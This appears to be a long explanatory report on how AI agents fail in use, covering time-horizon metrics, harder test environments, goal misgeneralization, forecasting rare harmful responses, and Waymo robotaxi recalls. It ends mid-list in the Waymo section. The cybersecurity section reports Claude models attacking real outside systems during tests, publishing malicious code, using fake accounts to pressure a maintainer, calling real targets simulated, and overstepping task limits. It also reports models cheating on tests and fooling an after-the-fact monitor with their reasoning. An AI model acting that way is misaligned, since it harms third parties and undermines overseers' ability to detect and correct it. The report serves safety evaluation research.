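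Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had earlier criticized the use of human time to measure task difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they argued that GPT-4's horizon could be 30 seconds or 20 minutes, depending on which reasonable set of questions was used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) partly supports this. In METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, so the measure isn't as arbitrary as Marcus and Davis suggest. METR itself calls human time a very imperfect proxy and expects horizons on other kinds of work to differ enormously.

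Human experts also fail long tasks, which is another reply to the demand for 80% or 99% reliability. Ord notes that METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks (Ord gives 6.25%, which is an arithmetic error). They may have done better than that because people are better at correcting their mistakes, or because a few very strong contractors kept the average up. Either way, requiring an AI model to complete 80% of such tasks holds it to a much higher standard than the contractors met.

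On this view, a model's horizon should be the longest task length at which it is still at least as reliable as people. That is where METR's curve for the model crosses its curve for the contractors. For GPT-5, the curves crossed at about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its original 50% horizon.

The method breaks down when the two curves are nearly parallel, because a tiny change in either one can move their crossing point far. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, but this fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that better-motivated contractors would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. METR has warned that its contractors had weak incentives, so the human curve isn't reliable enough for such a sensitive comparison.

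An employer choosing between a contractor and an agent can fairly judge the agent by human reliability. Marcus's objection still stands, though, because an agent that matches people who fail four out of five 12-hour tasks isn't dependable. Employers cope with human failure by checking the work, and contractors can ask for help or admit that they are stuck. An agent with the same success rate would need similar checks, and probably more if it submits a plausible wrong answer instead of giving up.

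## Adding complexity to an agent's environment

A task can get harder even if its goal stays the same. An agent that can reconcile a company's accounts from three open files may fail if it first has to prepare an export, rebuild an index and decode the records. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) made 294 existing tasks harder in this way, and all six models tested completed fewer of them. Training agents in more varied environments helps them handle new tools and new game levels, but the evidence that it helps in unfamiliar kinds of environment is much weaker.

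### What makes an environment complex

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules that determine which actions an agent can take, what each action changes, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. Requiring an approval code before any order goes through changes the environment, while asking the agent to cancel an order instead of placing one changes only its task.

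The length of an environment's code is a poor measure of its complexity, because length depends on how the programmers wrote the code. Zhang and colleagues prefer measures such as the fewest steps that would solve a task, the number of choices at each step, and how long the agent waits for feedback. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many characters the agent reads at each step and how many steps it takes, counting each failure as 50 steps. A box-pushing puzzle was more complex than a simulated household on both measures, so realistic environments aren't necessarily complex.

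In τ-bench, GPT-4o did worse in the airline setting, which has intricate rules, than in the online shop, but the two settings also had different tasks. Jing and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same task. Both have the same goal, underlying facts and scoring, and they differ only in how the agent gets to the facts.

### From three files to 171 tool calls

The 294 tasks come from three benchmarks. Claw-Eval-Live covers business workflows, Workspace-Bench-Lite covers work with many linked files, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers work on a computer's command line. Each task goes through the same process:

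1. GPT-5.6 Sol examines the environment and plans changes to it. For Claw-Eval-Live it chooses from 17 kinds, such as splitting up a file, moving records into an archive, or requiring a preparation step before an export. It can link the changes, so that one step needs something that another step produces.
2. Software carries out the plan.
3. A checking program confirms that the agent could still recover all the original information using the tools it has. If not, GPT-5.6 Sol gets an error report and revises the plan.
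4. The accepted version becomes the starting point for another round, up to a maximum of ten. The process can stop earlier if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fails the task three times.

One task asks the agent to match a company's customer, bank and invoice records and report any discrepancies. In the original environment, the agent only had to open three files. The first round of changes made it look up links and prepare an export before it could see the records. The second round kept those steps and also made it recover an archive, a data format and an index. The third added restrictions on how the records were encoded.

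DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made three tool calls in the original environment and scored 0.98 out of 1. In the final version it made 171 calls and scored zero. It was still gathering records when it reached its limit of 50 turns. (A turn is one response from the model, which can include several tool calls.)

Success fell in all 18 comparisons:

| Model | Claw-Eval-Live | Workspace-Bench-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
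|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.67% → 28.57% | 70% → 51% | 89.89% → 47.19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.71% → 26.67% | 61% → 49% | 88.76% → 44.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.76% → 13.33% | 65% → 48% | 88.76% → 42.70% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.86% → 22.86% | 67% → 49% | 86.52% → 41.57% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.86% → 5.71% | 63% → 46% | 91.01% → 43.82% |
| GLM-5.2 | 80.95% → 23.81% | 59% → 45% | 80.90% → 39.33% |

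The original scores predicted the new ones poorly. Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tied on the original Claw-Eval-Live, but Qwen completed four times as many of the harder tasks. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, which used DeepSeek's failures to help decide when an environment was hard enough. Kimi K3's failures weren't used this way, and its score still fell by 71 points.

These figures don't estimate how much ordinary complexity lowers success, because GPT-5.6 Sol was deliberately making the tasks harder. Real companies have archives, export procedures and awkward file formats, but they rarely combine them to make an agent fail.

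Some of the harder tasks could also be faulty. Three researchers compared 20 pairs of environments from each benchmark and found no problems, but a sample of 20 could miss faults even if they affected more than 10% of a benchmark's tasks. Faults at that rate couldn't explain the fall on Claw-Eval-Live, but they could explain much of the smaller fall on Workspace-Bench-Lite.

### Linked requirements or just more work

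Jing and colleagues took 15 of the harder Claw-Eval-Live tasks and removed the links between steps, while keeping the individual changes. They also rebuilt the environments in other ways. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted every version once:

| Version | Tasks completed | Average turns | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 15 | 2.9 | 7 |
| Harder version | 0 of 15 | 50.0 | 227 |
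| Harder version with links removed | 15 of 15 | 19.1 | 86 |
| Harder version, rebuilt from scratch | 1 of 15 | 49.7 | 164 |
| Rebuilt, each round starting from the original | 14 of 15 | 21.2 | 90 |
| Rebuilt with only six kinds of change | 12 of 15 | 18.5 | 40 |

A moderate amount of extra work did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. It finished every task in the environment without the links, despite needing more than six times as many turns as in the original environment, but finished none when the links were present.

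The links may not explain the whole fall, because removing them also removed the work they required. Every run in the full version hit the 50-turn limit. The agent may have lost track of how the steps fitted together, or it may have understood this but run out of turns. Longer runs also give small errors on each step more chance to compound. Running the same tasks with a much higher limit would help to separate these explanations.

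The checking program confirms that a route to the information exists, but not that an agent can complete it within the 50-turn limit. The agents also had the same time limits as in the original tasks, three to ten minutes. Some of the harder tasks are possible under these conditions, since Claude Opus 5 completed 30 of the 105 on Claw-Eval-Live.

DeepSeek's success rate across all 105 tasks fell mostly in the first two rounds of changes, from 83% to 60% after one round and to 17% after two. After one round, runs averaged 34 turns, well below the limit, though some may have reached it.

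How a company should respond depends on why the agent fails. If the agent runs out of turns, the failure is easy to notice, and the agent needs a higher turn limit. That limit could be large, since the harder versions of the 15 tasks used about 370 times as much text as the originals. If the agent misunderstands the links, it may fail however many turns it gets.

### How many game levels an agent needs

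An obvious remedy is to train agents in more varied environments. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues measured how much variety video-game agents need. They built Procgen, a collection of 16 simple games with software that can generate an almost endless supply of levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, keeping the total amount of practice the same, and tested them on new levels.

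Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels, depending on the game. Larger neural networks also did better on new levels than smaller ones trained on the same 500 levels.

In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order. In most games they became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A developer who tested the agents only on the familiar sequence would have badly overestimated their abilities.

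### Skilled agents with the wrong target

Even 100,000 training levels can leave out an important kind of variety. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

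Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Such an agent can do more damage than one that fails to finish the job, as happened in the harder business tasks.

To find out what the agents were aiming for, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. An agent that had learned to reach the wall should have stopped there, but the agent kept running through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

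A simple success rate can hide this problem, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

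The original levels varied in their layout and obstacles, so the agents learned to handle new layouts and obstacles. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. Developers can fix this easily once they know about it, but they have to think of the distinction themselves because their agents' training scores won't reveal it.

Different kinds of variety can also have different benefits. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), more varied layouts or object positions helped agents start a second set of tasks performing about as well as they had on the first. But only more variety in topology, meaning how the parts of the world connect, helped them do better when they returned to the first set.

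### Training today's agents in varied environments

Jing and colleagues also used their harder environments for training. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen3.5 models on recordings of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at work. One copy learned from 8,428 recordings made in ordinary environments, and the other from the same number made in harder ones. The copy trained on the harder environments did better in all nine comparisons, by 7.0 to 14.6 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, the largest model scored 38.2% with the harder training and 23.6% with the ordinary training.

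The researchers tested the trained models only on the original benchmarks, so this result doesn't show that training restores what models lose when their environment becomes more complex. The recordings from harder environments were probably longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra training text. The training tasks came from a separate collection, and checks found no overlap with the benchmarks, but both involved broadly similar computer work.

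In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer modern equivalent of the Procgen experiment. They generated 1,000 simulated applications, such as shops and travel services, and trained a small model by reinforcement learning in 10, 100 or 526 of them. Training in 10 applications made the model much worse on outside benchmarks, training in 100 helped substantially, and training in 526 helped more. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a similar trend with diminishing returns, where going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85.

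The gains were much smaller on hard tasks. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use, training in 526 environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls, but by only 1.1 points on those that need the most. The model also got worse at recognising when it shouldn't use a tool. Wang and colleagues suspect their reward encouraged tool use too strongly.

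Developers may be able to predict some of these gains. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models at Apple on different mixtures of simulated apps and tasks. With up to 512 training tasks, drawing them all from eight apps worked best. From 4,096 tasks upwards, it was better to spread them over 64 apps. They fitted this formula for an agent's score on tools it hadn't trained on:

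P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)ᵛ

A is the number of apps, S is the number of different starting databases for each task, D is the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the task, and T is the number of tasks per app. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted the other constants to the results. The first part of the formula is a ceiling that rises with the variety and complexity of the data, and the second is how close the agent gets to that ceiling. Adding more tasks in the same apps therefore helps less and less.

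Szot and colleagues used the formula to forecast larger training runs, with up to 16 times as much compute. Its average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the total number of tasks. This is encouraging for predictability, but the forecasts covered the same benchmarks that the researchers had used to fit the formula. They also warn that the formula may not hold for training data produced in another way.

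### Unfamiliar kinds of environment

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need to train under many different sets of rules, because practice in one environment mainly improves performance in that environment. They propose measuring the problem by the average size of the gap between an agent's score in its training environment and its scores elsewhere. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks in its training environment, 90% in one new environment and 50% in another. Its average in the new environments is still 70%, but the average gap is 20 points, so a customer who relied on the 70% figure would misjudge how well the agent performs in either one.

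Their paper argues a position and doesn't test it with a training experiment. Liu and colleagues provide some relevant evidence. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments and tested each copy in the other three. These are the results for the version that had first studied examples from three of the four:

| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other three |
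|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | +60.6 points | −6.7 points |
| Box-pushing puzzle | +35.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Online shopping | +28.7 points | −4.7 points |
| Science laboratory | +20.2 points | −2.2 points |

Scores fell in all twelve pairings of a training environment with a different test environment. The drops were smallest with the laboratory and the puzzle, which also took the most steps. The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish a pattern.

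Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent observed during training. This raised the combined score in the other environments in all six of their tests, by 6% to 43% of its previous value. But in 14 of the 15 individual results, the agents still did worse than before their training. Szot and colleagues also found that irrelevant data in training helped.

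These losses support the claim that training in one environment doesn't prepare an agent for others, but they don't show that training in many environments would, because each agent trained in only one. Wang and colleagues come closer to testing that, since their benchmarks include some kinds of work that their 526 training environments left out. Agents of all three sizes improved at customer-service conversations, which the training didn't cover. They showed no clear gain in operating a web browser or searching the web. Each completed only one or two more browser tasks than before, out of about 34, and the changes in web search were just as small.

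Many agents may never need to handle completely unfamiliar rules. Zhang and colleagues accept that if an agent will always work in the same software, giving it more tasks there may be enough. They suggest developers could also train it on modified copies of that software, with different layouts or data. The CoinRun results are a reason to vary even details that have always been the same, in case the agent has come to depend on them.

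## Rare behaviour that testing misses and wide use reveals

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to roughly forecast responses too rare to show up in testing, using tests up to about a thousand times smaller than the use being predicted. The method assumes that the queries people send resemble the ones in the test. Claude models later entered real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, under conditions that Anthropic's safety tests had never included.

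### How likely each query is to go wrong

Most safety tests collect one response to each query and check whether it shows the unwanted behaviour, but a model might refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues learn more from the same queries by estimating each one's elicitation probability, the chance that a new response will show the behaviour.

The direct way to estimate this probability is to send the query many times and count the harmful answers. This takes a lot of computation and is impractical for a probability of one in a billion. For most of their experiments, the researchers instead wrote down one specific harmful sentence and looked up the probability the model gave to each token in it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence, even if the model never produces it. This method misses harmful answers in any other wording.

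The queries most likely to elicit a harmful response often account for most of the risk. Suppose people send 10,000 queries, of which 9,999 each have a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting a harmful response and the other has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one harmful response is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from that one query. A random test of 100 of these queries would have only a 1% chance of including it.

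Risk can also build up across many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful response. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing one, at least one harmful response is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also observed this, so they forecast both the risk from the worst single query and the chance of at least one harmful response across all queries.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

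The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare they are, such as one query in 100 or one in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries than the test contained.

The straight line is equivalent to a power law:

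−ln Q(n) = A n⁻ᵇ

One query in *n* has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n), and A and b are constants. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability had almost the same form, with training compute in place of the number of queries.

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the tenth worst has 0.01%. Between the two, −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is three quarters of its previous value. The developer can keep multiplying by three quarters:

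| How rare the query is | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A test with one response per query would most likely have found no harmful responses. But across a million queries, the worst 1% would together produce at least two or three.

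The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast in the last row would be 15%.

We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a growing sample follow one of three patterns. The Gumbel distribution would give a straight line here, and the other two would give a curve. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, partly by analogy with scaling laws, and check whether that assumption works.

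### How accurate the forecasts were

To get enough queries, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that complies with harmful requests write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then drew tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast how four Claude models would respond to much larger sets. For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, not just the top ten. The table converts the average errors, which the researchers measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

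| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 20-fold | 330-fold |

The average error was 50-fold, but the forecasts for the worst query came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, where confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion does little harm. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

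The method did better in a more realistic experiment. The researchers sent each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and counted the responses that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of 1.5, while assuming that the worst query in use would match the worst in the test was off by a factor of three. When the worst query produced the harmful information more than half the time in the larger set but not in the test, the forecast had predicted this three times out of four.

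They also tested behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions on topics such as resisting a shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions like those companies write for their chatbots. Forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test had made the behaviour at least 50% likely, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

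The largest sets in these experiments contained 500,000 queries, whereas companies handle billions a day. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as Jones and colleagues tried. They expect the method to work over that range, but checking it would require generating and measuring the billion queries.

### Queries that the test leaves out

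A fair random sample can still miss something important. Suppose one query in 50,000 comes from people who have found a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 2% chance of including one of these. If it included none, the ten worst queries in the test would give no information about the trick, and the fitted line would greatly underestimate the true risk.

The problem is worse if the queries change after the test. Jones and colleagues did not study this kind of change, known as distribution shift. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest drawing tests from earlier use or from a small trial release. But they also point out that attackers adapt to a model, and that people find new uses for it as it improves.

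A developer could instead search for inputs that cause the behaviour, as researchers did with KataGo. But the search may find inputs so strange that nobody would send them, or miss the ones that people do send.

### Exercises connected to the real internet

Evaluators often measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes seven runs of such exercises in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

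| Model | Runs | What happened | How its reasoning described the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped on recognising a real company | Simulated, until near the end |
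| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took over an outsider's machine after failing to abort its task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic found the first six of these runs by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of roughly one in 23,500. A later scan of 481 million records, covering much more than cybersecurity, found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

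The rate was low mostly because the circumstances rarely arose. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its stated limits, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure would probably be lower in a fixed exercise, because the software running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the result fits Jones and colleagues' view that risk is concentrated in a few inputs. But their method could not have forecast the behaviour, because Anthropic's safety tests had never combined an impossible task with mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

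Those tests did contain a faint signal. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded only accepting that something was impossible. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on safety, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now considers that decision a mistake.

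### How the models treated signs that the setting was real

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It called them closer to operational failures because the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that description, and that the company shouldn't have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

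The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged such signs only 1% of the time. It described 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the rest.

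The researchers replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the setting was real, just as it was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A message explicitly stating that the connection reached the live internet stopped it from pursuing its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

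A reminder about the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A company that states its rules once, at the start of a job lasting many hours, may therefore get less protection than a short test would suggest.

Opus 4.7 failed for another reason. When researchers paused its run and asked about the target, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. More proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. A single test of whether models respect real targets would not have distinguished these two failures, which need different remedies.

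### The UK replay

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This time the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth of that model's 43. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

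UK AISI then recreated the challenge in simulation. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed it too.

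This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a blunt statement stopped the model. The placement of the statement may explain the difference, since Anthropic's reminders lost their effect within a few turns. The two teams also used different exercises and wording.

### Better behaviour, or better recognition of tests

Newer Claude models did better in both sets of simulations. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

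Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. It gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, the copy averaged about 2.8, while the released model averaged about 4.1. But this measurement also came from simulations, so the extra practice may have partly taught the copy to behave well in tests.

Newer or more capable models don't always behave better. UK AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In July, it had found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability rose. It suspects training methods have a large influence. If so, nobody can forecast this behaviour from a model's size or general ability.

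A model that recognises a test can look safer or more dangerous than it is. It will look safer if it responds by behaving better than usual. UK AISI acknowledged in April that it couldn't rule this out for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither of which had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests. A model will look more dangerous if it treats a simulation as permission to do harm, provided it can tell simulations from reality.

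The incidents give good reason to doubt that a simulated test can forecast how often a model will fail in use. Suppose a model does something harmful only when it concludes that its surroundings are fake, and then in 40% of runs. If it reaches that conclusion in 80% of test runs, its failure rate in the test is 32%. If it reaches the same conclusion in one of every 1,000 real tasks, its failure rate in use is 0.04%, or 400 failures in a million tasks. Evaluators can't forecast the second rate without knowing how often the model mistakes real tasks for simulations, which a simulated test can't measure.

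The calculation also assumes that the model's conclusion causes its behaviour. Mythos 5's replays cast doubt on this, because stronger evidence that the setting was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. If the talk of simulation is partly an excuse, the model might do the same harm in a setting it recognised as real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as fake. This advice is sensible because the same kind of reasoning accompanied several of the real attacks.

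Most customers don't ask a model to attack anything, and Anthropic considers these failures unlikely in ordinary use. Its released models also have safeguards, which evaluators had switched off. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. But in simulated software and data work that a model couldn't finish within its limits, Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. How often customers set impossible tasks like these is unknown.

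Monitoring real use avoids the problem of making a test realistic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the largest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as queries change. But one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the reasoning in those records led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in these records, but Anthropic designed them to catch attempts to escape a test environment, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar kind of failure.

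## Waymo's robotaxis in more cities and on freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. Between September 2025 and November 2026, its cars passed stopped school buses, blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut, drove into flood water and entered closed freeway lanes. Three of these four problems came back after Waymo's first fix. Waymo also reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, which is compatible with these failures because most of them didn't cause a crash.

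### How fast the fleet grew

Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, according to a New York Times report published that month in The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*. The cars served 15 metropolitan areas and provided about 500,000 paid trips a week.

Federal filings give a more exact record. A company that recalls a vehicle or its software has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, how many vehicles the fault may affect. Most of Waymo's recalls cover nearly every car that can drive itself without a person inside:

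| Filing | Vehicles | Reason for the recall |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same badly towed vehicle |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, poles and other barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floods |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes, and officers directing traffic |

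The first two counts come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and the last from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). By these figures the fleet grew tenfold in under three years. Even the filings only approximate the number of cars on the road. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated the fleet at 2,000 in October 2025, less than two months before Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles.

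Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the New York Times that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. Waymo still has to prepare for each city. Its cars rely on maps, and the company limits the roads and weather in which they may drive without a human driver. It also trains police and fire crews to deal with the cars, and had trained more than 25,000 people by December 2025. Within about a month in summer 2026, Waymo went fully driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa.

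### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that the water swept the car into a creek. The sensors had worked, but the software made the wrong decision about what they detected.

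On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This first fix didn't change how the cars make driving decisions. Waymo called it an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one.

A month later another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta. The street flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert, and Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on those alerts. The restrictions may not have applied there anyway, because they were for higher-speed roads. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

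This was closer to a failed forecast than to a failed software patch, which is how The Next Web described it. If a car will drive into deep water, the company has to predict which streets will flood, and a storm can flood a street within minutes.

Waymo had better warning in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, but it helped only partly. The company had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and doesn't appear to have announced a final remedy.

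### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars usually did stop, but some set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two features that worked badly together:

1. Waymo's cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles.
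2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users are about to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, while the bus's stop arm was still out.

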